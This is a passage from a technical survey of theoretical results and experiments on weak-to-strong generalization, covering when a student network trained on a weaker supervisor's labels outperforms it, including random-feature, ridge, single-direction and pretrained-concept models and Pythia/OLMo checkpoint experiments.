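At time 5 the student has learned more than 99% of the target component in its labels and only about 5% of the orthogonal error. Its error is about one eighteenth of the supervisor's. If the strong ceiling is an error of zero, PGR, computed from errors instead of accuracies, is about 0.94. By time 1,000 the student has also learned the supervisor's mistakes and no longer improves on the supervisor. Stopping too early is even worse, because at time 1 the student has not yet learned the target.

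The example depends entirely on the gap between the two rates. If the student learns both parts at rate 1, its error at time t works out as

e + (1 − e) × exp(−2t)

which never falls below e. The student is then just a scaled-down copy of the supervisor, and the supervisor, being the best fit in its feature space, already has the right scale. If the student learns the error faster than the target, it does no better. In all of these cases the labels have exactly the same error of 0.04.

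### How large the gain can be

A linear network, where σ is the identity, shows most clearly why a narrow network's mistakes would fall in slowly learned directions. Medvedev and colleagues give it inputs with a few strong coordinates, which vary a lot, and very many faint ones, which vary little. The target depends only on the strong coordinates.

Suppose one strong coordinate has a variance of 1 and a million faint ones have a variance of 0.0001 each. Each unit in the supervisor sums all the coordinates with random weights, so it mixes the strong coordinate with faint ones whose combined variance is about 100. A supervisor with 10,000 units can average away most of the faint coordinates' contribution, leaving an error of roughly 100/10,000 = 0.01. That error is spread over the million faint coordinates, and the student learns each of them 10,000 times more slowly than the strong one. A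 student that stops training at the right time therefore learns almost none of the supervisor's error and ends with an error of around 0.01² = 0.0001.

For any fixed number k of strong coordinates, the theorem shows that the student's error is at most k times the square of the supervisor's, up to logarithmic factors. In simulations with one strong coordinate, the best student error was about 1.12 times the supervisor's error raised to the power 2.03, which is close to what the theorem predicts.

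For ReLU networks the proven gain is smaller. The inputs lie on a sphere and the target is a polynomial with only even powers. If the supervisor is wide enough, the ratio of the student's error to the supervisor's goes to zero as the supervisor grows, so PGR approaches 1. To say how fast, Medvedev and colleagues need the Gaussian universality assumption, under which random features produce the same average errors as Gaussian variables with matching correlations. It gives

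student's error ≤ (supervisor's error)^1.49

for inputs with more than 200 dimensions, again ignoring constants and logarithms. A tenfold cut in the supervisor's error then cuts the bound on the student's error about 31-fold, compared with a hundredfold in the linear case. PGR hardly registers the difference, since it approaches 1 under either exponent. Simulations with 32-dimensional inputs gave an exponent of 1.85, so the researchers suspected that 1.49 was too pessimistic.

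No exponent above 2 is possible in this setting. A student that starts from zero acquires between none and all of each component of the supervisor's function. Geometrically, this confines it to a ball whose diameter runs from zero to that function. The squared distance from the target to the nearest point of the ball is

¼ × [√(1 + 3e) − √(1 − e)]² ≥ ¾e²

and ¾e² is the lower bound that Medvedev and colleagues prove. A supervisor with an error of 0.1 could in principle have a student with an error as low as 0.0075. With a supervisor error of 0.9, only a little better than always answering zero, the student's error is at least 0.61 however wide the student is and whenever it stops. The weakest supervisors therefore leave the least room for recovery, which is awkward if the hope is to supervise models on tasks that humans barely understand.

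In the published version of the paper, Medvedev and colleagues extend this limit to arbitrary features, including pretrained ones, and to a broad class of learning rules. Good features alone therefore do not overcome it. But the argument assumes that the student starts from zero, so it does not cover a student whose pretrained weights give partly correct answers before it sees any weak labels. It also does not rule out the gains from voting, where the labels for similar inputs contain independent errors.

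### When the improvement is quadratic

Oliveira and Paquette closed the gap between 1.49 and 2 for ReLU networks whose target is a pure spherical harmonic. Spherical harmonics are the building blocks of functions on a sphere. A harmonic's degree measures how quickly it varies; for example, the product of two coordinates has degree 2. If the inputs have d dimensions, the student takes roughly d times longer to learn each additional degree, so with 100 dimensions it learns degree 2 about 10,000 times faster than degree 4.

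Their theorem is about formulas that approximate the two networks' errors in high dimensions, and applying it to actual ReLU networks requires assuming Gaussian universality. Simulations match the formulas closely, but nobody has proved that the approximation holds for this two-stage training. The earlier bound with exponent 1.49 also requires universality, though the weaker result that PGR approaches 1 does not.

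The size of the gain depends on the supervisor's width and on when the student stops. Write the width as d^α. The supervisor can then learn harmonics of degree below α, and if the target has degree k, its error is of order d^−(α−k). Take a target of degree 2 and a supervisor of width d⁷, whose error is of order d⁻⁵:

- If the student stops before it has learned degree 2, it misses the target and its error stays near 1.
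- If it stops after degree 2 or degree 4, its error is of order d⁻¹⁰, the square of the supervisor's.
- After degree 6, it has begun to copy the supervisor's mistakes and its error is of order d⁻⁷.
- From degree 8 on, its error is of order d⁻⁵, no better than the supervisor's.

The supervisor's mistakes are mainly near the highest degree it can learn, here around 7, and the student has to stop before reaching that degree. The window for stopping is fairly wide in this example, but there is none when the supervisor is too narrow to learn the target at all, because the supervisor's and student's errors then both stay near 1.

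Most targets mix several degrees, and a good time to stop training the student for one degree may be a bad time for another. Oliveira and Paquette construct a target that is almost all degree 2, with a tiny degree-4 component, and a supervisor wide enough to learn both. Either component alone would allow quadratic improvement, but with both present the best exponent falls from 2 to 5/3, because by the time the student has learned the degree-4 component, it has also copied some of the supervisor's mistakes about the degree-2 component.

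In a second example, the supervisor is too narrow to learn the degree-4 component of the target. Its total error still goes to zero as the number of dimensions grows, because that component shrinks, but the student improves on the supervisor by at most a constant factor. The student can remove errors that the supervisor added, but it cannot restore a part of the target that the supervisor failed to represent. So a low supervisor error does not guarantee a large gain. The gain depends on how much of that error the supervisor added and how much comes from parts of the target it failed to learn.

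### Other ways to filter out errors

The two parts of the supervisor's error are bias and variance. Averaging many supervisors that differ only in their random features would cancel the clutter each one adds and leave a slightly scaled-down version of the target. This average has error e² (the bias), and individual supervisors vary around it with variance e(1 − e). Early stopping moves the student towards the average supervisor, even though the student is trained on the labels of only one.

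*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) generalizes this account to a family of loss measures that includes squared error. It ties the student's improvement to how closely the student approximates a posterior-mean supervisor, an average over plausible supervisors. This formulation does not mention early stopping, and other methods can serve the same purpose.

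One is regularization, a penalty that discourages complicated solutions. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study ridge regression, which fits a linear model while penalizing the sum of its squared weights. The supervisor trains on a limited number of noisy labels, so a supervisor with too small a penalty fits some of the noise. The best penalty for the supervisor is

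λ* = noise variance × (number of inputs / number of training examples)

With a noise variance of 0.5 and twice as many examples as inputs, λ* is 0.25. If the supervisor was trained with a ridge penalty of 0.25 or more, the student can't outperform it with any ridge penalty. If the supervisor's penalty was smaller, a student with more examples than inputs outperforms it with any sufficiently small penalty. A student with fewer examples than inputs needs a penalty between two thresholds, and in some settings no penalty works.

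A small example shows how the correction works. If the supervisor's output is a target of squared size 1 plus independent noise of squared size 0.25, shrinking the whole output by 20% adds an error of 0.2² = 0.04 on the target but reduces the noise to 0.8² × 0.25 = 0.16, so the total error falls from 0.25 to 0.20. The student can improve without shrinking some directions more than others, because the supervisor fit too much noise in all of them. Shrinking would not help in the random feature setting, where the supervisor is already at the best scale.

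Moniri and Hassani also let the student penalize some directions more than others. With a penalty pattern that suits the target, the student can beat even a supervisor with the best uniform penalty. They suggest that a suitable pattern could come from the architecture or from pretraining. (A further result of theirs, on hard features, requires a pretrained student.)

*Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) combines ridge penalties with random features. Both models train on finite data, and the student's error can follow a better scaling law than the supervisor's, falling faster as data and units increase. The gain in random feature networks therefore does not require a perfectly trained supervisor.

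A shortage of data can also act as a filter. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) removes nearly every advantage the student might have. The supervisor and student are linear models with the same input features and the same training rule, and both train until they fit their labels exactly, with no penalty or early stopping. The supervisor learns from correct labels with noise added, and the student learns from m fresh inputs labelled by the supervisor.

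If the number of student examples m is at least the number of inputs p, the student reproduces the supervisor exactly. With fewer examples, many linear models fit the labels, and the training rule picks the one with the smallest weights. The student then keeps only the part of the supervisor that lies in the m directions spanned by its examples. With m = 100 and p = 400, it keeps a quarter of the supervisor's directions on average, but it keeps more of the directions in which the inputs vary a lot. If the target contributes more to the supervisor's output in those directions and noise contributes more in the others, the student discards a larger share of the noise than of the target's contribution. When the inputs vary equally in every direction, it discards the same share of both and gains nothing.

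In simulations with 400 inputs and a supervisor trained on 200 examples, the student began to outperform the supervisor at about 17 examples when the variance of the inputs fell off fairly slowly from one direction to the next, and at about 38 when it fell off faster. With more noise in the supervisor's training labels, the student in the second setting did better than the supervisor with one or two examples, worse with 3 to 29, and better again with more. The student's advantage shrank towards zero as its number of examples approached 400.

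Zeinalpour and Najafi then return to linear random feature networks, still without early stopping, and find that the student outperforms the supervisor only if it has more features than the supervisor. The student must also be short of either examples or features, and the scarcer of the two determines how much of the supervisor's error passes to the student. They note that Busbridge and colleagues, in *Distillation scaling laws* (2025), observed a similar effect in language models, where adding supervisor-labelled data eventually removed the student's advantage. The theory does not establish that the cause is the same in language models.

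### A student that learns its own features

Everything so far concerns models that learn a weighted sum of fixed features, but real networks also change their features as they train. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) proves a gain for a student that learns its features starting from random weights.

Their items resemble pictures made of three patches, two with signals about the correct label and one with noise. Some signals are easy and others are hard, as a dog's face might be easy to recognize and its tail hard. The hard signals can appear with either sign, as if the tail were sometimes printed in negative. The supervisor is a linear network that adds up its responses to the patches, so whatever it learns from a positive hard signal pushes it toward the wrong label when the signal is negative. On items with only hard signals, it does no better than guessing. The student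 has a layer of ReLU units, and different units can respond to the two signs.

Some items contain both an easy and a hard signal. The supervisor labels these correctly using the easy signal, and the student learns that the hard signal also predicts the label. The student can then use the hard signal to classify items that contain only that signal, where the supervisor's labels are random. The proof requires enough mixed items relative to hard-only items for the correct labels to outweigh the random ones.

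In a simulation, 40% of the items had only easy signals, 30% had only hard ones and 30% had both. A supervisor that gets all the others right and guesses on the hard ones should be right 85% of the time, and the actual supervisor scored 85.1%. The student's result depended on how many items the supervisor labelled for it:

- With 75 items, the student memorized the noise and ended close to the supervisor's accuracy.
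- With 2,000 items, it fitted every label, wrong ones included, and still beat the supervisor on new items.
- With 20,000 items, it became almost perfect early in training and then got worse as it went on to fit the wrong labels.

When data is abundant, Oh and colleagues prove that a student stopped at the right time gives the true label even for the training items that the supervisor mislabelled. They observed in experiments that the student gets worse with further training, but did not prove it.

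Another experiment used pairs of handwritten digits, with some digits darkened until they were barely visible. The student improved on its supervisor with 1,000 or more labelled items, but not with 500. The largest gain was from 85.9% to 88.3%, at 1,000 items. The gains at larger sizes are small compared with the variation between the five runs, so the experiment only weakly supports the predicted rise and fall.

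Unlike Oliveira and Paquette's student, this one can learn signals that its supervisor cannot represent. In their setting, the supervisor's labels contain almost no trace of the component it failed to learn. Here the labels still carry information about the hard signals, because hard signals often appear alongside easy ones. The quadratic limit does not apply to this student because it builds new features during training. Its error can approach zero while the supervisor remains wrong on 15% of the items.

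### Whether a latent skill is involved

None of these gains requires the student to have learned anything before it sees the weak labels, so they cannot come from pretraining. It is less clear that the student lacked the skill in the strict sense.

A very wide ReLU network with random features can already express the polynomial targets in these proofs as weighted sums of its units, so a linear probe trained on enough correct labels could read the target out of the network before any other training. The rate at which the student learns a direction also plays much the same role as salience in a language model, because it determines which of the available functions the student learns first. The student of Oh and colleagues comes closer to lacking its skill. It had only 50 random filters of each kind for inputs with 2,000 dimensions per patch, and a probe on those filters would recover little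 of the hard signals.

In EleutherAI's Bayesian terms, each of these students still needs a prior that favours the truth over the supervisor's mistakes. The researchers supply it through their choice of setting, either by placing the target in directions that the student learns quickly or by letting hard signals appear next to easy ones.

The result in the linear example depends heavily on the choice of target. Suppose the target is one of the million faint coordinates instead of the strong one. The supervisor's 10,000 units span only about 1% of the available directions, so it captures about 1% of the target and has an error of about 0.99. Its mistakes now lie almost entirely in other faint coordinates, which the student learns at the same rate as the target, so no stopping time brings the student's error below the supervisor's. The student could still learn this target from correct labels,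 given enough time, so the failure comes from the weak labels and not from a lack of capacity. Pretraining could help by making the target one of the directions the student learns quickly. This is why these proofs are compatible with those of Yao and colleagues and others, in which a student without pretraining fails.

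## Proofs that need a pretrained concept

The random feature students did not need pretraining because their targets lay in directions that they learned quickly. Yao and colleagues study a case where the correct labels depend on a single hidden direction in the data, which an untrained student does not learn quickly. In their setup, pretraining amounts to roughly finding that direction.

### One hidden direction

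Each input x is a list of d numbers, and the correct label is

y = f(v\*·x)

where v\* is a direction of length 1, v\*·x is how far the input extends along it, and f is a fixed curve. The supervisor and the student use the same curve and differ only in their directions. The supervisor labels an input f(v_weak·x), and the student has to find a direction of its own, w. The alignment of two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. The supervisor's alignment with v\* is positive but less than 1.

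Yao and colleagues model pretraining as principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction of greatest variance in unlabelled data. Their inputs have variance 1 + λ along a dominant direction v and variance 1 in every direction perpendicular to it. The student starts from the direction PCA finds when it trains on weak labels.

This helps only if PCA can recover the dominant direction, v, from the data and v is related to the task. Suppose the student pretrains on four times as many inputs as there are dimensions. If λ is below 0.5, PCA returns an essentially random direction. At λ = 1, where v has twice the variance of any other direction, PCA returns a direction with an alignment of about 0.77 with v. If v has an alignment of 0.9 with the target, the student starts with an alignment of about 0.77 × 0.9 ≈ 0.70 with the target. PCA does not distinguish a direction from its opposite,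 so the student uses the weak labels to choose between them.

### Why a random start fails

A student without pretraining starts in a random direction. Whether it can find v\* from there depends on the curve's information exponent, the degree of the simplest trend the curve shows when averaged over the inputs. A curve that rises on average has exponent 1. The curve z² − 1 has no average slope but has average curvature, so its exponent is 2. With inputs of variance 1, z³ − 3z has neither, and its exponent is 3. Yao and colleagues assume an exponent of at least 3 to model difficult skills such as complex reasoning.

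The exponent sets how strongly correct labels pull the student towards the target at the start of training. If the student's alignment is m and the exponent is k, the average pull is proportional to m^(k−1). In 10,000 dimensions, a random direction typically has an alignment of about 0.01 with the target, so with k = 3 the pull is around 0.0001 of its full strength. The theorem covers training that uses each sample once, with the number of samples proportional to the dimension d and the step size proportional to 1/d. All the steps together therefore change the alignment by something like 0.0001, about a hundredth of its starting value. With an exponent of 1, the pull would not depend on m, and the same samples would move the student much closer to the target.

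In the limit of many dimensions, the student ends training as far from the target as it began, even if every label is correct. But this result depends on the amount of data and the training method. Awano and Suzuki cite known results on how many samples such targets require. Gradient training that uses each sample once needs about d^(k−1) samples, which is 100 million for an exponent k = 3 in d = 10,000 dimensions. For polynomial curves, methods that first transform the labels can learn from a number of samples roughly proportional to d. So the target can be learned without pretraining, but not by this method with this amount of data.

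### What a warm start guarantees

The main theorem concerns a student that pretraining has placed inside a region around v\*, where its alignment with the target is at least some threshold τ. After T steps of training on weak labels, its expected squared distance from the target satisfies

E‖w − v\*‖² ≤ q × (2 − 2τ) + (1 − q) × (7δG/μ + 2φ²/μ²) + small terms

where q = (1 − δμ/d)^T.

- **2 − 2τ** is the squared distance from the target to the edge of the region, so it limits how far away the student can start.
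- **q** is the weight that remains on the starting point. It begins at 1 and shrinks with training, faster if the steps are larger (δ) or if the loss on correct labels curves more sharply around the target (μ).
- **7δG/μ** is the jitter from updating on one example at a time, where G limits the size of the updates. Smaller steps reduce it.
- **2φ²/μ²** comes from the supervisor's errors. φ bounds the difference between the average update on weak labels and the average update on correct ones, and more data does not reduce it.
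- **The small terms** vanish as the number of dimensions grows.

The theorem also requires φ and the step size to be small enough that the second bracket is less than 2 − 2τ. The bound then falls during training from the edge of the region to a floor that depends mainly on the supervisor.

That floor is never below the supervisor's own squared distance from the target. A student that pointed exactly where the supervisor points would fit the weak labels perfectly, so training on them would not move it. Substituting this into the inequality behind the theorem shows that φ/μ is at least the supervisor's distance from v\*, provided that the supervisor is inside the region. The supervisor's term in the bound is then at least twice its squared distance. If that squared distance is 0.01, the bound cannot fall below 0.02. If the supervisor is outside the region, the student was already closer to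 the target before it saw a label. So the theorem can guarantee that a well-pretrained student stays closer to the target than a poor supervisor, but not that weak labels bring a student closer than its supervisor if it started farther away. The student may still do better than the bound.

The guaranteed region is also very small. Yao and colleagues compute radii between 0.6 and 6.1 degrees for three example curves. A student 6.1 degrees from the target has a squared distance of about 0.011, compared with 1 for a supervisor with an alignment of 0.5. Pretraining would have closed about 99% of that gap before weak supervision began. These radii are worst-case, and a simulation suggests that the usable region can extend to about 50 degrees.

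### Overtaking the supervisor on the way

The simulations show more than the theorem does. They use 200 dimensions and a supervisor with an alignment of 0.5. A student that started at an alignment of 0.1 did not beat the supervisor within 2,000 steps. Students that started at 0.7 or 0.9 improved quickly, levelled off well ahead of the supervisor, and then slowly drifted back towards it. Because these students were ahead from the start, a different simulation is better evidence that the labels contribute something. Its student started behind the supervisor, at about 0.4, and still overtook it, as long as the learning rate was neither too small nor too large.

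A little geometry suggests why. In a space with many dimensions, the student's error from pretraining and the supervisor's error will usually be at right angles to each other. Suppose that training turns the student straight from its starting direction to the supervisor's. If the student starts at alignment a and the supervisor is at b, the best alignment with the target along the way is

√[(a² + b² − 2a²b²) / (1 − a²b²)]

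| Student's starting alignment | Best alignment on the way to a supervisor at 0.5 | Final alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.5 |

The student's error and the supervisor's error partly cancel between the two directions, much as the chess players' blunders did. The pretrained student in effect supplies one of the estimates being averaged. A student at 0.4 can therefore overtake a supervisor at 0.5, while a student at 0.1 adds almost nothing. Real training does not follow a straight path, but the simulated students behaved in the same general way.

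The final column shows that with many more samples, even a student from a random start escapes its initial position. But this student can represent its supervisor exactly, so if it trains to the end it becomes a copy of it, as the random feature students did. This happens with or without pretraining, which affects only how good the student is when training stops.

The simulations are informative about starting points but not about hard targets. They use the curve z³ − 3z, whose exponent is 3 only if v\*·x has a variance of 1. Yao and colleagues set λ to 15, which makes the variance 1 + 15ρ², where ρ is the alignment between the dominant direction and the target. At ρ = 0.7, the variance is about 8.4 and the curve's average slope is about 22. The theorem requires a slope of 0, so the simulated target has a strong linear trend that a hard target would lack.

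### When the student cannot copy its supervisor

A student that cannot reproduce its supervisor will not become a copy of it, even with more data. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a simple bound for this case. Their student keeps its pretrained representation fixed and fits only a final function on top of it. The functions available to it must form a convex set, meaning the average of any two of them is also in the set. The weighted sums of a fixed list of features form such a set, so the bound applies to the common practice of training only a network's last layer.

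If the target is in the set, and the student is the function in the set that best fits the supervisor's labels, then

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement

where the errors are mean squared errors and the disagreement is the mean squared difference between the student's outputs and the supervisor's. If the supervisor's error is 0.25 and the disagreement is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.15. The strong ceiling has an error of 0 here, so PGR, computed from errors, is at least 0.4.

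The proof treats the supervisor, the student and the target as the corners of a triangle. The student is the point in the convex set closest to the supervisor. If the angle at the student were less than 90 degrees, moving the student slightly towards the target would bring it closer to the supervisor, and convexity would keep it in the set. But the student is already the closest point, so the angle must be at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared length of the side from supervisor to target is then at least the sum of the squares of the other two sides. In experiments by Charikar and colleagues on artificial and real data, the gain closely matched the disagreement.

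As with Li and Cai's linear students, the gain comes from supervisor mistakes that the student cannot reproduce. If the student's representation is rich enough for it to copy the supervisor exactly, the disagreement between them is 0 and the bound guarantees no gain. Pretraining that adds features can therefore remove the guarantee if those features also help the student imitate its supervisor.

When the target lies outside the set, the guarantee weakens quickly. Let ε be the error of the best function in the set, which is the error of the strong ceiling. Charikar and colleagues show that the bound then gains an extra term of order √ε. With unlimited data, the same triangle argument gives an explicit version:

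student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement + 2 × √(disagreement × ε)

In the example, a ceiling error of 0.001 adds 2 × √(0.10 × 0.001) = 0.02, which raises the guarantee from 0.15 to 0.17. A ceiling error of 0.025 adds 0.10, which cancels the 0.10 subtracted for disagreement. The guarantee is then 0.25, the supervisor's own error, even though the ceiling error is only a tenth of that. With n labelled examples, the guarantee also includes terms that shrink only as n^(−1/4), so halving them takes 16 times as much data.

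ε is one way to measure how far a skill is absent. It is 0 if some function of the pretrained features gives the correct answers, and it grows as the features lose touch with the target. The bound does not prove that a student with a large ε will fail, only that disagreement with the supervisor no longer counts as evidence of improvement. A student that lacks the concept may disagree with its supervisor because it is wrong. This limits a practical attraction of the result, which is that developers can measure disagreement without any correct labels. They cannot check whether ε is small without them.

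### Concepts the student already mixes

Somerstep and colleagues take a less favourable view of training on weak labels. They model a pretrained language model as a weighted mixture of concepts, each a different way of responding to an input. The target is one of these concepts. In their example, the target is a pirate persona. A weak supervisor, Falcon-7B, answers questions in a pirate's voice but gets some facts wrong. For instance, it says John Wayne played Billy the Kid in a film that starred Paul Newman.

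In the mathematical version, each concept is a direction at right angles to the others. The supervisor's direction overlaps with the target concept and no other, but it may also contain an error outside the student's mixture. Finetuning fits the weak labels while keeping the student near its starting point. Somerstep and colleagues prove that the finetuned student has error from both the weak labels and its starting point, and that more weak labels do not remove this error.

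The student can still beat its supervisor. Suppose the pretrained student puts a weight of 0.7 on the target concept and 0.3 on one other, so its squared error is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. The supervisor has 0.9 of the target plus a stray error of size 0.4, for a squared error of 0.1² + 0.4² = 0.17. A student halfway between them has 0.8 of the target, 0.15 of the wrong concept and 0.2 of the stray error. Its squared error is 0.04 + 0.0225 + 0.04 ≈ 0.10, which is lower than either. The pretrained student's error and the supervisor's error partly cancel, as they did in the single-direction model. The negative result is that some error remains after this cancellation, however many labels there are.

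Their alternative, refinement, uses the weak labels only to identify the concept. The developers put some weakly labelled examples in the student's prompt and ask it to answer the remaining questions afresh. The student infers from the examples that it should sound like a pirate, but takes the facts from its own knowledge, and names Paul Newman. The developers then finetune the student on these new answers. The proven error bound has the form

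d × σ²/n + Σ (αₖ/α\*) × e^(−rm)

up to a constant factor, where σ² is the noise in the answers, n is the number of refined answers, m is the number of examples in each prompt, α\* is the target concept's weight in the pretrained student, and the sum runs over the other concepts, with weights αₖ. The rate r is lower for worse supervisors.

Pretraining enters through the ratio αₖ/α\*. With r = 0.1, the sum falls below 0.01 after about 92 examples if the target concept has a weight of 1%, and after about 138 if it has a weight of 0.01%. A hundredfold drop in weight adds only 46 examples, so a concept can have very little weight and still be easy to elicit. At a weight of 0, the ratio is infinite and no number of examples is enough. Somerstep and colleagues argue more generally that the problem is intractable without some link of this kind between the target and the pretrained student.

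The refinement experiments used GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini. After ordinary finetuning on a weak model's pirate answers, the students picked up the style but became less accurate than before. For example, when asked for words that rhyme with "instruct", GPT-3.5-Turbo said in a pirate's voice that it would help, but gave no rhymes. Students finetuned on refined answers were about as accurate as the original models. Refinement also improved GPT-3.5-Turbo on two sets of mathematics problems where ordinary finetuning failed, though it did little for GPT-4o-mini. Pretraining had certainly exposed these models to pirates and arithmetic, so the experiments concern latent skills, as the theory requires.

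Somerstep and colleagues also object to the usual measure of success. In their view, weak-to-strong generalization has occurred only if the student outperforms both its supervisor and its own starting performance. By that standard, a student that starts at an alignment of 0.7 with a supervisor at 0.5 must end above 0.7.

In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) allow the concepts and the supervisor's errors to take more general forms. They prove that the refined answers then generally do not converge to the target as the amount of data grows, because the student confuses concepts. If the examples in a prompt lead the student to the wrong concept 10% of the time, a tenth of the refined answers will follow the wrong concept, however many there are. Longer prompts reduce the confusion but do not eliminate it. The paper also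 describes an idealized procedure that does converge to the target by mathematically undoing the mixing of concepts. This procedure may not be practical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning, and it too assumes that the student's mixture contains the concepts that make up the target.

### Skills that come from different places

A supervisor may also teach the student something it lacks, while pretraining supplies something the supervisor lacks. Moniri and Hassani analyse a target with two parts:

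y = f_easy(x·β_easy) + f_hard(x·β_hard)

The easy part has an information exponent of 1, and the hard part has a higher one. The paper compares this to holding a conversation in an unfamiliar language, which requires vocabulary and grammar that are easy to learn but specific to the language, and logical reasoning that is hard to learn but carries over from other tasks.

The supervisor is a two-layer network with random starting weights. It is trained for one step of gradient descent on correct labels, using a number of samples proportional to the number of dimensions. After that step, its weights are aligned with the easy direction, and their alignment with the hard direction goes to zero. The student is a similar network, except that pretraining has already aligned its weights with the hard direction. After one step on the supervisor's labels, the student's weights are aligned with both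 directions.

In this model the weak supervisor does teach the student a skill it lacked, but it is the easy skill, which the supervisor had already learned. Every difference between the student and its supervisor comes from pretraining, without which the student would also learn only the easy direction. The theorem concerns the directions in the network's weights and doesn't show that the student's test error is lower. It also covers only one training step, and Moniri and Hassani warn that prolonged training on the supervisor's labels can make the student forget the hard direction.

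Awano and Suzuki assume less from pretraining, which only narrows the target direction to a subspace with s dimensions, where s is much smaller than the dimension d of the full space. Training on weak labels then moves the student from a random start in the subspace to the target direction in about s^(3/2) samples, a number that depends on d only through logarithmic factors. In their simulation, d is 1,024 and s is 128, so s^(3/2) is about 1,450. The student's relevant units reached an alignment of about 0.95 within 10,000 steps. A comparison student with the same starting weights, trained on correct labels, had not converged after 20 million steps.

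The successful student was fast largely because it drew nearly all its training inputs from the relevant subspace. It also trained on a transformed version of the supervisor's labels. The other student had neither advantage, so the comparison does not show that weak labels are better than correct ones.

Of these proofs, this one comes closest to covering a partly absent skill. But it guarantees only that the student's error falls to the level of the supervisor's, so it does not show that the student becomes better than its supervisor at the target task. When Awano and Suzuki write that the student surpasses the supervisor, they mean that it learns the task while keeping other skills that the supervisor never had. The proof also requires a symmetric curve, which excludes odd functions such as z³ − 3z.

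### Why the proofs do not conflict

A student without pretraining succeeds in some of these theorems and fails in others because the theorems make different assumptions:

| Result | Target | Student's data | Features | Supervisor's errors | Role of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medvedev and colleagues | Simple functions that the student learns quickly | Unlimited | Fixed, random | Mostly in directions that the student learns slowly | None |
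| Moniri and Hassani, ridge regression | Linear | Proportional to the dimension | Fixed | Noise that the supervisor has overfitted | None |
| Oh and colleagues | Easy and hard signals that often occur together | Enough items with both signals | Learned | Random on items with only hard signals | None |
| Charikar and colleagues | Anything in the student's convex set | Unlimited, or finite with a penalty | Fixed | Partly outside the set | Supplies the features |
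| Yao and colleagues | One direction, exponent 3 or more | Proportional to the dimension | Learned | A constant tilt away from the target | Supplies a nearby start |
| Moniri and Hassani, two directions | An easy part and a hard part | Proportional to the dimension, one step | Learned | The hard part is missing | Supplies the hard part |

Changing one assumption is sometimes enough to reverse the result. Take the inputs of Yao and colleagues with λ = 15, and let the dominant direction be the target direction itself. The supervisor's alignment is again 0.5. Now replace the hard curve with a straight line, and give the student no pretraining, so that its weights start at zero. Its first gradient step points, on average, along the supervisor's direction with the dominant component multiplied by 1 + λ = 16. The supervisor's component along the target grows from 0.5 to 8, while its errors, which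 have a total length of 0.87, stay the same. The student's alignment with the target is therefore

8 / √(8² + 0.87²) ≈ 0.99

The alignment is about 0.96 even with only as many samples as dimensions, when sampling noise is considerable. After one step, the student far outperforms its supervisor, for the same reason as the linear networks with a few strong coordinates. Further training would bring the alignment back to 0.5. With a curve of exponent 3, a student with random starting weights learns nothing from a similar number of samples.

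In this example, the inputs contain the same information that PCA extracted in pretraining. The student can use that information while it trains on the weak labels if the target is easy. For a hard target, the student must extract it beforehand, unless it has far more data or a better training method.

An easy target is not enough, though. If the dominant direction is unrelated to both the target and the supervisor's errors, the student learns the target and the errors at the same rate and gains nothing, as happened with the faint coordinates in the linear networks. More data doesn't help here, but a pretrained student with even a rough idea of the target could still gain by averaging its own errors with the supervisor's.

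The difficulty of the target and the amount of data determine whether the student can learn from labels at all. Whether it then beats its supervisor depends on how the supervisor's errors relate to what the student learns easily. Pretraining can help with both, but architecture, regularization or the inputs can sometimes provide the same help.

Yao and colleagues accept that weak-to-strong generalization can occur without pretraining in some theoretical settings, but they claim that it requires pretraining in language models. The theorem cannot establish this claim because it does not show whether language models' tasks resemble a hard nonlinear function of one hidden direction or a linear function of a dominant one.

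## Experiments that vary the student's pretraining

Yao and colleagues also tested their claim on language models. They gave the same weak labels to checkpoints from early and late in pretraining.

### Checkpoints from two model families

The students were all 154 published checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 checkpoints of OLMo-7B. The supervisors were models from the same families with about a billion parameters. The task was to judge which of two replies to a user was better, using one dataset about helpfulness and another about harmlessness. From each dataset, the researchers took 4,000 examples with correct labels, 4,000 for the supervisor to label and 4,000 for testing. Each student trained once on its weakly labelled examples in batches of 16, for a total of 250 updates. The researchers repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

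Students from the earliest checkpoints did worse than their supervisors. Performance rose at later checkpoints, overtook the supervisors' and then levelled off, with some fluctuation. The pattern was similar for both model families and both datasets. For Pythia, students from roughly the first 15 checkpoints did worse than their supervisors.

Those 15 checkpoints cover less of pretraining than one might think. Pythia's developers saved 11 checkpoints in the first 512 of 143,000 training steps and then one every thousand steps, so the fifteenth comes from step 4,000, less than 3% of the way through. By then, the student had seen about one thirty-sixth of the data that a fully trained supervisor has seen. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times data, so the student had used about

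6.9 × 4,000 / 143,000 ≈ 0.19

of its supervisor's compute. The larger model was probably the weaker of the two at this stage, and it is no surprise that it failed to win.

A student's failure to beat its supervisor can be attributed to the weak labels only if the same checkpoint would have beaten the supervisor after training on correct labels. Yao and colleagues also trained ceiling models on correct labels, but their published curves compare the weakly supervised students only with the supervisor.

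The nearest substitute for a measured ceiling is a linear probe that Yao and colleagues fitted to each checkpoint's final layer using the datasets' own labels. The probe's accuracy rose steeply early in pretraining and then fluctuated, much like the students' accuracy. The earliest checkpoints therefore probably had a low ceiling and little or no gap to recover. Yao and colleagues attribute the students' later plateau to errors in the weak labels, but the probe's accuracy suggests that performance with correct labels levelled off as well.

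They then measured how closely the students' accuracy tracked the probe's over the first 50 checkpoints, and compared this with the model's loss on ordinary text. The figures below are R², the share of the variation in student accuracy that a straight-line fit accounts for:

| Student and dataset | Probe accuracy | Loss on text |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, harmlessness | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| Pythia, helpfulness | 0.66 | 0.37 |
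| OLMo, harmlessness | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| OLMo, helpfulness | 0.44 | 0.45 |

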